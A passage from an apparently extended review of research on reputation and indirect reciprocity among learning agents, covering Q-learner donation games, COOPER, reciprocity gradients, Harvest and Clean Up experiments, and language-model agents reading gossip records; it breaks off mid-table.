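A designer must also decide whether old verdicts expire with time or only when new evidence replaces them. Wu's system averages a fixed number of recent entries and adds a new one only when someone sees an agent do something worth judging. An agent that others keep removing from play has few chances to show that it has changed, so its bad reputation can persist. Wu suggests this is one reason rewards were less equal when opinions reached everyone. Verdicts that expire after a set number of steps would avoid this problem, but an over-harvester could then clear its record by staying out of sight.

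## Whether learning agents discover the value of a reputation

Even with accurate records and a good assessment rule, an agent may never learn that its reputation is worth protecting. Anastassacos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with ten reinforcement learners that met in random pairs and chose simultaneously whether to help each other. A central record stored each agent's reputation, which was assigned by stern judging, a rule that rewards helping good partners and refusing to help bad ones. Only one in a thousand judgments was wrong.

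Evolutionary models predicted about 70 percent cooperation when the benefit was five times the cost, but the learners hardly cooperated. They did no better than a control group in which everyone had a bad reputation no matter what they did. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

Each agent used Q-learning and picked an action at random a tenth of the time. After each encounter, it moved its estimate of the long-run reward from the action it had taken slightly toward

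reward just received + γ × best estimate for the next situation.

The second term lets a Q-learner take the future into account. But at the start of training, a good reputation has no future value. The labels "good" and "bad" mean nothing to the agents yet, so about as many of them will favor bad partners as good ones. Under the earlier condition for when helping is worthwhile, a good reputation is worth earning only if agents that favor good partners outnumber those that favor bad ones by about 20 percent of the population. Until then, each agent does better by refusing to help, and a good reputation loses value as more agents learn to refuse.

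### Fixed reciprocators and introspection

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always acted as discriminators. Cooperation jumped once these agents made up 20 percent of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. The remaining learners adopted the fixed agents' policy. The fixed agents did not help when the record gave everyone a bad reputation.

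The 20 percent figure is close to what the theory implies. In a group of ten with two fixed agents, two of a learner's nine possible partners are fixed. With a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, a good reputation is then worth 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1 in the next round. This is slightly more than the cost of 1, so a learner gains by helping a good partner even if every other learner always refuses. With only one fixed agent, a good reputation would be worth 0.55, which is less than the cost.

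The other remedy was an "introspective" reward, a weighted average of the agent's real payoff and the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself. The copy acts as the agent does, so the agent gets *b* − *c* from this imaginary game if it helps and zero if it refuses. If the imaginary game has weight *w*, and the agent and its real partner have the same reputation, helping changes the agent's reward by *wb* − *c*. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, helping therefore increases the agent's reward whenever *w* is above 20 percent, even if no other agent takes reputations into account.

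Fixed agents leave the learners' rewards unchanged, though the designer has to control part of the population. The introspective reward changes what every agent is trying to maximize. (The paper's formula and its text disagree about which part of the reward its weight applies to, so its best settings are hard to interpret.)

Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75 percent, because it gave agents a reason to cooperate but did not establish what the labels meant. Under stern judging, a group can also cooperate if all agents help only partners with bad reputations, since they then all get bad reputations and all help each other. Some populations split between this convention and that of helping only partners with good reputations. Combining introspection with about 5 percent fixed agents produced at least 90 percent cooperation.

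The task was harder when the agents also had to learn how to judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labeled both players and received no reward for doing so. Without help, the agents learned to defect. Even when half the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. With both remedies, they cooperated 80 percent of the time, usually under a rule equivalent to image scoring.

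### Agents that can see their own standing

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary simulations of 500 Q-learners whose rewards came only from the game. The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but ended up in mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and a control rule that labeled everyone bad.

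The two successful rules, stern judging and simple standing, both had a tipping point. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the rest of the population quickly switched to cooperation. Reaching that point took fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing.

Chiva Gil attributes the difference from the 2021 result to the learning algorithm and what the agents observe. Chiva Gil's agents could see both their own reputation and their partner's, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues describe agents that responded only to their partner's.

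An example shows why this matters. Suppose all the other agents are discriminators in good standing, the benefit is 5, the cost is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent in good standing that always helps gets 4 per round, worth 40 in total. An agent in bad standing receives nothing this round and pays 1 to restore its reputation, so its prospects are worth −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35. When an agent in good standing updates its estimates, it moves them toward these values:

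| | Agent sees its own standing | Agent sees only its partner's |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40 | 4 + 0.9*V* |
| Refuses | 5 + 0.9 × 35 = 36.5 | 5 + 0.9*V* |

In the right-hand column, *V* is the agent's best estimate for the next situation, which consists only of the next partner's reputation. That reputation depends on whom the agent happens to meet, so *V* is the same whether the agent has just helped or refused. Refusing therefore looks better by 1. An agent that refuses does lose help in the next round, but Q-learning attributes the loss to whatever the agent does in that round.

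An agent that can't see its own standing may still learn to cooperate in a cruder way. If it refuses to help for long enough, its rewards fall, and it lowers its estimate of the value of refusing until helping looks better. This may be how the learners in the 2021 experiment came to cooperate alongside the fixed agents.

Chiva Gil also compared several versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging. Populations reached the tipping point more easily when the updates were partly random, and when the size of each update depended on how often an agent had been in a situation and tried an action.

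Geng and colleagues explain why randomness can help agents escape mutual defection. Their agents update their estimates from a batch of recent encounters. Small batches make these estimates noisy, so agents sometimes overestimate the value of helping, and if enough do so at once, the group can escape. In a stag hunt, the escape rate falls exponentially as the batch gets larger. Noise can also end cooperation, but it does so less often if cooperating has the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

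In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that started out as defectors learned to cooperate under each of the leading eight. A population of 100 also did so under image scoring, the rule that failed for Chiva Gil. The results probably differ because Geng and colleagues' agents had to refuse bad partners in that simulation, whereas Chiva Gil's could help them.

Q-learners can cooperate without having learned to value reputation. Geng and colleagues found that two learners in a donation game with no records can get stuck cooperating most of the time if they start with high enough expectations and explore too little. When the benefit is five times the cost, this can happen at any exploration rate below about 55 percent. Experiments therefore need control groups with meaningless reputations, like those that Anastassacos and colleagues and Chiva Gil used.

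### Cooperation that leaves a minority out

Agents may also learn to treat partners differently for reasons other than their conduct. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The groups differed only in their labels. Each agent could see its partner's reputation and whether the partner belonged to its own group, and the assessment rule could treat encounters within and between groups differently. They measured fairness as the ratio of the worse-off group's average payoff to the better-off group's.

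They first checked 65,536 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy for each group. If the majority always refuses to help, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members. This makes sense when the benefit of helping is five times the cost, because minority members meet each other only about a tenth of the time, so a good reputation within the group is worth only about half the cost of helping. The majority, however, can sustain cooperation when the minority always refuses. In 68 stable combinations, the minority does so while the majority treats the two groups differently, for instance by helping only its own members.

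The learning agents did not reach every outcome that was stable in theory. When the benefit was ten times the cost, stern judging and close variants led to nearly the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness, but several other rules did not. With smaller benefits, the result under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents started as discriminators.

When one of Smit and Santos's agents received a donation, the learning algorithm credited it to the agent's most recent action as a donor. Under these rules, that action had set the agent's reputation, so the agents didn't have to work out for themselves which action had earned the donation.

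A companion paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), tested stern judging within groups combined with image scoring between them. Some populations learned to cooperate with everyone, but in many only the majority benefited. This can be hard to see in the overall cooperation rate because the minority is only a tenth of the population.

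### Choosing partners on limited evidence

Learners can sometimes cooperate without a shared record if they can choose their partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied 30 Q-learners that each picked a partner for a prisoner's dilemma in every round. The agents remembered only the last action they had seen each of the others take, and their rewards came only from the game.

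Leung and colleagues found that mutual cooperation stayed below half of all games when agents knew only how others had treated them. They then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. This gave each agent about two extra observations per round, and more than 90 percent of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents learned to copy the last action they had seen their partner take, which made defecting unprofitable.

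Groups of 50 reached about 85 percent mutual cooperation with one observer per game, and adding a second observer raised it back above 90 percent. More random exploration reduced cooperation to below 80 percent, because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally and defectors could exploit them. These agents did not need verdicts or gossip, but the result depends on partner choice as well as information.

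### The influence attribution problem

In the earlier table, an agent only had to learn that good standing is worth more than bad. The path from an action to its reward is often much longer. Lin and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing this path the influence attribution problem. An action affects how later partners treat the agent and also those partners' own reputations, and so on. Some of these effects eventually return to the agent as rewards, mixed with the effects of everything else it has done.

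In Lin and colleagues' donation game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor. Suppose Ana gives to Ben, Ben rates her, and Carl later decides how much to give Ana. The effect of Ana's gift on Carl's is

(effect of the gift on Ben's rating) × (effect of the rating on Ana's score) × (effect of the score on Carl's gift).

Say these effects are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. If Ana gives 0.1 more, Carl gives her 0.036 more. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, Ana gives up 0.1 and gets back 0.18, so the larger gift is worthwhile.

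Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the rewards that follow different actions, without calculating these effects separately. Ana loses the 0.1 immediately, so it is easy to detect, but the 0.18 is hard to detect among everything else that affects her rewards. Agents therefore often learn to give nothing, or to treat everyone the same.

### One learner in an established population

Lin and colleagues' solution, the reciprocity gradient, calculates how a change in the agent's policy would affect its rewards through other agents' reputations. The agent first watches the others and trains neural networks to predict their gifts and ratings. It then simulates whole episodes with these models and uses the chain rule from calculus to find which changes to its own gifts and ratings would increase its total reward. If *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s reputation score, its total effect on agent *j*'s score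 is

d*sⱼ*/d*sᵢ* = ∂*sⱼ*/∂*sᵢ* + Σₖ (∂*sⱼ*/∂*sₖ*)(d*sₖ*/d*sᵢ*).

The first term is the direct effect, and the sum adds every indirect effect through a third agent *k*. The rewards are those of the donation game, with no bonus for reputation.

In the main test, the learner faced two agents with fixed policies. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learner therefore had to earn good ratings and give good ratings to the right agent. The learner reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark. TD3, a standard algorithm, and Ren and colleagues' LR2, which multiplies an agent's rewards by its standing, both learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

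Repeated dealings between the same agents partly explain the 99 percent. When each pair met only once, the figure fell to 79 percent. The learner still chose carefully whom to help, but gave everyone the same rating. In a separate test against stern judges, it only had to learn how much to give, and it reached 93 to 95 percent in groups of 5 to 30 agents.

These experiments put one learner into an established population. The other agents' policies were fixed, and some of them already responded to reputation, so a good reputation was valuable from the first episode. The results show that an agent can discover this value from its own rewards, but they don't establish whether a whole group of such learners would begin to respond to reputations. The learner also did not become generous for its own sake. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, it exploited even partners in good standing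 when that increased its reward.

### Learning to judge and act together

Song and colleagues tackled the harder problem with COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to judge others and how to act on their judgments at the same time. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0, and shares its scores with its neighbors in a social network. A round has three steps:

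1. The agent's gossip module combines its own scores with its neighbors' scores.
2. Its policy chooses an action based on its partner's score and on what others seem to think of the agent itself.
3. Its interaction module updates the partner's score, using the last two encounters between them.

All three parts are neural networks, and training adjusts them together to reduce a combined loss:

*L* = *L*env + λconf *L*conf + λent *L*ent.

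The first term makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the agent expected. Since the policy depends on the scores, this term also trains the two modules to produce scores that lead to choices with higher rewards. The conformity term, *L*conf, is the squared difference between the agent's scores after gossip and its neighbors' average scores. The last term is meant to encourage exploration.

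Song and colleagues say that COOPER learns entirely from the environment's rewards. That is true of the experiments in which all agents learn from scratch, where the weight on the conformity term, λconf, was zero. When they put one COOPER agent among agents that already had a rule, they set λconf to 0.5. The conformity term pulls the agent's opinions toward its neighbors' whether or not this increases its rewards from the environment, though it doesn't reward the agent for having a good reputation, as LR2 does. The agent's success in adapting to existing rules is therefore weaker evidence that COOPER can learn from rewards alone.

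One of these tests used fixed agents that helped only partners with scores above 0.5. On their own, they never helped anyone. Each act of help raised the helper's score by 0.25, so without gossip the COOPER agent had to help a partner three times before that partner would help it. It learned to do this, and when it was at the center of the network, the others began helping each other too. In a mixed population, it helped unconditional cooperators slightly less often than the rest, because they would help it anyway.

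When all agents learned from scratch, COOPER achieved more cooperation than LR2 or a standard learner without reputation modules. But the level of cooperation varied a great deal. In these donation games, the benefit was 0.5, the cost was 0.3, and a few agents had most of the network's connections:

| Setting | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents that can misreport their scores | 47% |
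| 10 agents, all scores starting at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, all scores starting at 1 | 38% |

Song and colleagues suspect that larger groups cooperated less because gossip took longer to reach everyone. All three group sizes had the same number of training steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

Removing the gossip module clearly reduced cooperation, and removing the interaction module prevented it. However, each pair met about five times per episode, and the agents remembered how their last two encounters had gone, so some of the cooperation was probably direct reciprocity.

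Song and colleagues also tested COOPER in the coin game, where two agents move around a small grid and collect colored coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. COOPER agents cooperated, but the improvement over other methods was only moderate. The researchers suggest that agents in this more complex setting need more information than a partner's score provides.

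### A rule that rewards nobody for helping

COOPER agents invented rules unlike the leading eight. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to alternate between helping and refusing the same partner. An agent lowered its partner's score by about 1 after helping and raised it by about 1 after refusing. Two such agents help each other in one round, earning 0.2 each, then refuse each other in the next and earn nothing.

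Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium. They consider an agent that refuses once when it should help, then goes back to following the rule. It gains 0.5 in that round and loses 0.3 in the next, for a total of 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rule throughout.

But an agent that always refuses would do better. As Song and colleagues describe the rule, the partner's next choice depends on its own last choice, so it would keep helping every other round whatever the other agent did. Always refusing would therefore earn an average of 0.25 per round instead of 0.1. If the description is accurate, these agents kept cooperating because they had not learned to take advantage of each other.

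### Failures of incentive and failures of learning

A researcher can tell whether agents fail to cooperate because of incentives or because of learning by holding everyone else's behavior fixed and working out what would earn one agent the most reward. If refusing to help earns the most, the agent has no incentive to help, and a better learning algorithm would only teach it to refuse sooner. If helping earns the most and the agent still refuses, it has failed to learn.

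In Lin and colleagues' main test, the reciprocity gradient found a policy with much higher reward than TD3 and LR2 did in the same population, so those two algorithms failed to learn a policy that was available. Image scoring failed in Chiva Gil's simulations because it gives agents no lasting incentive to treat good and bad partners differently. Shunning is a less clear case, because helping a good partner can still benefit an agent, but hardly any good partners are left after a few errors.

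The learners in the 2021 experiment probably faced both problems. A good reputation brought no benefit at first because nobody responded to it, so the learners had no incentive to earn one. A few fixed agents could correct that. But even among discriminators, the learners would have struggled to recognize the value of a good reputation because they couldn't see their own standing. It is hard to say how much each problem contributed, since Chiva Gil's simulations differed from the 2021 experiment in population size as well as in what the agents saw and how they learned.

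Better learning algorithms should help agents that overlook the value of a good reputation, but they could make COOPER's alternating agents less cooperative. An agent that learned to refuse every time would more than double its earnings, but if all the agents refused every time, none would earn anything.

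## Simulated harvesting with reputation scores

Agents in Harvest cannot help one another, so they cannot respond to an over-harvester by refusing help. They can only aim the time-out beam at it or avoid it. A good reputation is therefore useful mainly if it protects an agent from the beam.

Two teams have added reputation scores to Harvest. Dougherty and colleagues showed agents the scores without changing their rewards and found almost no effect. Wu and Arlei Silva also rewarded agents for having a good reputation, and their agents collected more than twice as many apples as agents without reputations.

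### Scores without a change in rewards

Dougherty and colleagues ran their experiment during the fifth AI Safety Camp. They rebuilt the 2017 version of Harvest, including its 25-step time-outs, and trained ten agents in it. Each agent learned separately and maximized only its own reward from picking apples.

Each agent saw the area in front of it as a set of grids marking the positions of apples, walls and other agents. The team added a grid with the reputation score of every agent in view. Unlike the 2017 agents, these agents could in principle spare careful harvesters and aim at reckless ones.

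A central program updated the scores at every step, following fixed rules. The team tested two kinds of evidence:

- Depletion: an agent's score fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed near one without picking it. The change was larger for isolated apples, because losing one makes regrowth in that area much less likely.
- Aggression: an agent's score fell when it hit another agent with the beam.

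The team hoped agents would learn that hitting over-harvesters with the beam made the orchard last longer and increased rewards overall. They compared three groups of agents: those with the beam and the scores, those with only the beam, and those with neither.

Agents with scores used the beam slightly less often than those with only the beam. The scores had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality, especially compared with the effect of removing the beam. The team lists one trial per condition, so the small drop in beam use could be ordinary variation between training runs.

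Dougherty and colleagues write in their abstract that their system "promotes multi-agent cooperation without modifying the agents' reward functions". That was the project's aim, but the experiment did not achieve it.

### Why the scores changed so little

The team offers a separate explanation for each kind of evidence. They expected violence to go with lower total rewards, but including tagging (their word for using the beam) increased total rewards and made harvesting less sustainable. If attacks raise the group's total, agents have little reason to shun an attacker with a low score. For depletion, it was unclear whether the agents hit greedy harvesters more often than careful ones.

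The finding about depletion is enough to explain the result, because a selfish agent should ignore its score if others hit it equally often whether it strips a patch or spares it. By the earlier estimate, restraint benefits an agent only if taking an extra apple raises its chance of an immediate time-out by at least about 45 percentage points. A better learning algorithm would not have taught these agents to protect their scores, because a high score brought them no clear benefit.

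One reason the agents didn't aim at low scorers may be that an agent gains from removing any nearby rival. Suppose a reckless rival would pick 3 apples during a time-out and a careful one would pick 2. Hitting the reckless rival instead of the careful one saves one more apple, but the nine remaining agents share it, so the attacker can expect to gain only about 0.11 apples from the better choice. It would have to detect that small gain among everything else that affects its rewards.

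Dougherty and colleagues suggest that their agents may also have behaved too much alike. If all ten are about equally greedy, a score is little help in predicting which one will strip the next patch.

The scoring rules made the problem worse. Under the aggression rule, attacking an over-harvester lowered an agent's score as much as attacking a careful harvester. Image scoring has the same flaw. The depletion rule also let an agent strip one patch and recover some of its score by walking past the apples in another.

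The team spent most of the program building the environment and had little time to try other designs after the first one failed, so their experiment is weak evidence that visible scores can never work in Harvest. It does show that publishing a score is not enough to make agents respond to it. The team did not try adding a few fixed agents that already respond to reputations, which got learners to cooperate in the 2021 donation game.

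### Rewarding agents for a good reputation

Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents*, from October 2026, also has ten agents in Harvest. Instead of a central score, every agent has its own opinion of each of the others. Agents judge each other by the rules described earlier, and the system then works in three steps:

1. An agent that sees something worth judging gives it a mark of +1 or −1. Its new opinion is α × old opinion + (1 − α) × mark, where α is between 0 and 1.
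2. Each agent replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, including itself.
3. The system averages everyone's opinions of an agent. The agent's reputation, *E*, is the mean of its most recent averages and lies between −1 and 1.

The agents see these opinions as colors. Another agent looks red if the observer's opinion of it is negative, and yellow otherwise.

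The researchers let agents share opinions with no one, with others within a distance of 5, or with the whole population. They trained each version ten times, for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents without reputations peaked at about 67 apples each per episode, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the orchard. The average step at which they harvested apples fell from about 480 to 260. With reputations, agents collected more than 110 apples each at all three sharing ranges.

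These totals count only apples, but the agents were learning to maximize something else. At every step, an agent's training reward was

apples picked + β*E*,

with β set to 1. This is a very large bonus. An agent with a perfect reputation would receive 1,000 from it over an episode, about nine times what it could expect from apples.

Even a slight loss of reputation could outweigh the reward from eating an apple. Suppose one witness sees an agent eat a scarce apple and lowers its opinion of that agent from 0 to −0.1. The average opinion among the nine other agents falls by about 0.011. If the agent's reputation falls by the same amount and stays there, the agent loses 0.011 in reward at every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 0.011/(1 − 0.99) = 1.1, slightly more than the apple was worth. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the apple even if the others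 never treat the agent differently.

The agents without reputations had neither the colors nor the bonus, so comparing them with the other agents cannot separate the effect of information from that of the bonus. Wu describes this comparison as a way to isolate the effect of introducing reputation. No version of the experiment lets agents see the colors without also rewarding them for their reputations. The one additional test, in the appendix, drops the rule that penalizes every agent near bare ground.

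The bonus may also explain the study's other main result. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, the researchers drew new groups of five in every round. Agents without reputations always ended up defecting, while those with reputations cooperated about 95 percent of the time. Cooperators always earned good marks, and defectors got bad marks only from agents that had cooperated. In the long run, an agent's reward per round, including the bonus, was therefore roughly:

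| | All others cooperate | All others defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Agent defects | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Without the bonus, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating in both columns. With the bonus, cooperating is better when the others cooperate and no worse when they defect, even if all agents ignore each other's reputations.

Sharing opinions more widely made little difference in this game. Wu suggests that agents learned enough by watching the four others in their group. Another possible explanation, based on the table, is that the bonus made cooperation worthwhile at every range.

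### How far opinions should travel

Comparing the ranges is more informative about reputation itself, because all three versions had the same bonus. In the example with one witness, only that witness sees the offender as red if agents don't share opinions. If everyone shares, all nine agents hold an opinion of −0.011 and see the offender as red. The average opinion is the same in both cases, so the offender's bonus initially falls by the same amount, but sharing lets more agents treat the offender differently.

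In Harvest, wider sharing increased both sustainability and the number of apples collected. Without sharing, sustainability varied greatly between training runs but the number of apples did not, so some groups evidently collected most of their apples much earlier than others. Groups in which everyone shared improved more slowly at first and took the lead only after about 5,000 episodes.

The bonus may also help explain why agents were most accurate in targeting those with bad reputations when everyone shared information. Firing at an agent in good standing reduces the attacker's bonus, and better information makes that mistake easier to avoid.

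Sharing with everyone produced these gains but lowered equality below the level in groups without reputations. Wu attributes this partly to agents in time-out having few chances to repair a bad reputation.

A group can harvest more in total than another even if one of its members does badly. Suppose nine agents collect 120 apples each and the tenth, often in time-out, collects 30. The average is 111 and equality is about 0.93. If every agent collected 50 apples instead, equality would be 1, but the average would be only 50.

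Time-outs can also make harvesting more sustainable by reducing the number of agents picking apples, as they did in the 2017 study. They probably don't explain the overall gain in this study, since agents with reputations spent less time out of play than those without. But groups that shared with everyone had slightly more time-outs than groups in the other two versions with reputations, which may partly explain why they harvested more sustainably.

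Sharing opinions only with nearby agents avoided most of these problems. It kept equality and peacefulness about as high as they were without sharing, and achieved most of the improvement in sustainability. Wu considers it the most balanced of the three. But the study assumes that agents report their opinions honestly, and an agent that could lie about its rivals might gain more from a wider audience.

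### A reputation motive in Clean Up

Two older projects, both first published in 2021, also combined information about conduct with additional rewards. They show different ways of adding to the reward, and one includes an experiment with people.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes et al., 2021) uses the game Clean Up, in which five players share an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river some distance away, and apples grow only if players clean it. A player who goes to clean the river helps everyone but can't pick apples in the meantime. Cooperation therefore means doing work, rather than holding back as in Harvest.

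The researchers trained 120 agents in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents could see how much every member of their group had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, they had this information only for agents nearby. To the reward from the game, the researchers added

−α × max(group average − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − group average, 0).

α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent thus received a penalty of about 2.7 for cleaning one unit less than average and about 0.18 for cleaning one unit more. The larger penalty represents a wish not to look worse than others, and the smaller one a dislike of being exploited.

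The researchers then ran the game with 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar.

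| | Anonymous | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: points per group | 339 | 604 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 |
| People: points per group | 982 | 1,227 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 |

People and agents played with different settings, so the useful comparison is between the two columns within each group. Agents earned 78 percent more when they were identifiable, and people earned 25 percent more.

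The result for the agents doesn't isolate the effect of information, because anonymity changed their reward as well as what they could see. The added penalty depends on what an agent knows about the group's average.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) returned to the same experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They argue that the added term is not a taste for altruism, because by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. They think it helped agents discover that cleaning increases their reward. But we would also expect a small penalty at the end of training if it were a successful deterrent, since agents that have learned to avoid a penalty seldom incur it.

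They also note that selfish agents generally don't learn to cooperate in such games unless researchers modify them. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues still found that agents using a standard algorithm rarely clean the river.

The human result is closer to a test of information alone, because the researchers paid people half a penny per point in both conditions. But people already care what others think of them. On a seven-point scale, participants' average concern about how others viewed their cleaning was 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. For many of them, this concern may have acted like a reputation bonus. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation must explain the result.

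The information also helped people coordinate. They took turns at the river slightly more evenly when they could identify each other, and turn-taking statistically accounted for about 71 of the 245 points groups gained. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing whose turn it was. Players in both conditions could also fine each other, giving up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, and they may have chosen targets better when they knew who had done the cleaning.

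Cooperation was probably easier to start in this game than in Harvest. People who cleaned while all the others did little collected about 150 apples on average, compared with about 110 when nobody cleaned much. The human game thus had the greed condition described at the beginning, because a player could gain by letting others clean, but not the fear condition, because a player did not lose by being the only one to clean.

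### Rewarding agents for punishing with the group

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, rewarded agents for enforcement instead of good conduct. The agents could see a record of every time one agent could have punished another by hitting it with a beam, and whether it did. Each agent trained a neural network on this record to predict what the group would punish. The agent then received a bonus for punishing behavior the network predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

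The researchers tested this in two games where agents must agree on what work to do and share it. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berries in three colors, and each color grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. In the other game, a version of Clean Up, apples grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

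In both games, an agent's color showed the last work it had done, and agents that had just eaten usually turned gray. This simple public record let others recognize free riders even if they hadn't seen them free-riding. A first hit froze the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterward removed it for 25 steps and cost it 10 points.

Groups with the enforcement bonus earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the harm done by punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from how agents used the beam, not from less punishment.

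The bonus rewarded agents only for punishing, not for doing their share of the work. They had to learn from the game's own rewards that doing their share was a way to avoid being hit. The results suggest that selfish agents will change their behavior once others reliably punish the right targets. But the designers had to reward enforcement, and a second hit carried a far larger penalty than a time-out does in Harvest.

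The researchers also tested how much it mattered that the record was public. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than agents without the bonus, but worse than those with the full record. As in Wu's study, wider access to information helped when agents already had an additional reward.

Shared enforcement did not guarantee a good norm. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves. The norms could also be fragile. Training of the prediction network normally stopped after 50 million steps. When it continued past that point, rewards rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stopped a bad behavior, the network no longer received examples of it and lost the ability to predict that the group would punish it.

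### Separating information from the bonus

Dougherty and colleagues' experiment still appears to be the only direct test of visible reputation scores in Harvest that leaves rewards unchanged. Song and colleagues trained agents without a reputation bonus in 2026, but they used donation and coin games. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* did not change rewards in a harvesting task, but its signal carried no information about past conduct.

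The closest comparison is the set of prisoner's dilemma experiments by Ren and colleagues described earlier. Showing agents each other's ratings was almost enough for cooperation in the milder game, but in the harsher one agents cooperated only when ratings also affected their rewards. This result and the size of the bonus in *Gossip Agents* suggest that the bonus accounts for much of the improvement there, though only a direct experiment can show how much.

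Such an experiment would need four groups of agents, with the same version of Harvest, judging rules and learning algorithm:

| | No reputation bonus | Reputation bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't see reputations | Wu's comparison group | Not yet tested |
| Agents can see reputations | Not yet tested with Wu's design | Wu's three versions |

Comparing the two groups without a bonus would measure the effect of reputation information alone. The group with a bonus but no visible reputations would show whether agents conserve apples simply because the designer rewards them for it. If visible reputations helped only when agents also had the bonus, neither of Wu's existing groups could have revealed it.

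As a further control, the researchers could shuffle the colors at random before showing them to agents. The agents would have the same amount of information to process, but it would be useless for judging others. Any difference between this group and the group with accurate colors would then depend on what the colors reveal about conduct.

The researchers would also have to record how much more often agents hit over-harvesters than careful harvesters in similar situations. That would show whether agents that still strip the orchard lack an incentive to harvest less, or have one but haven't learned from it.

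If the agents don't respond to reputations at all, the next step would be to add fixed agents that fire only at those with bad reputations. Two in ten would be a reasonable start, since that share was enough in the donation game. Harvest may need more, because the fixed agents have to be close enough to an over-harvester to hit it.

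## Language-model agents that see each other's records

Researchers can show language-model agents a record without training them on any reward, so these agents seem well suited to testing the effect of information without a bonus. However, it is hard to work out why they cooperate.

### What an unchanged reward means for a language model

A language model in a game experiment reads a description of the rules, the payoffs and its goal, then writes down a choice. It does not learn from rewards the way the agents in Harvest do. Its points may appear as text in the next prompt, but they don't alter the network. The reward function is unchanged only in the sense that none operates during the game. An instruction in the prompt, such as to maximize the agent's own points, takes its place.

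A language-model agent may cooperate because the record gives it a reason to, but it may also cooperate because its developers trained it to be helpful, because its training data included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, or because of how the prompt describes the game. Experiments therefore need a control group without reputations. In a prisoner's dilemma from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), strangers commented publicly on each other's choices, and agents running on GPT-4o Mini cooperated 95 percent of the time. Without the comments, they cooperated 91 percent of the time, even though no future partner could find out what they had done.

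Training can also make agents destructive. *Social Priors* (2026) tested specially trained models in the lake simulation described at the beginning. The 15 groups trained in an "antisocial" condition kept the fishery going for 1.1 months on average, and none kept it going for 12 months.

### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

Zhu and colleagues' main experiment is a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Nine copies of the same model play, and no pair meets twice, so no agent can return a favor directly. Each agent makes four decisions as a donor. The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and gives it a discount factor of 0.99.

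After each decision, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. Every agent can read all earlier messages before it acts. The control group plays the same game without messages.

In some versions, the researchers tell the agents in the prompt that the game will end after 36 rounds. Self-interested agents should then refuse to help, even when they can gossip. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so a good reputation is worthless in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. In the other versions, the researchers describe the game as endless. They in fact stop every game after 36 rounds, so the versions differ only in what the agents are told.

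The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem before answering.

| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
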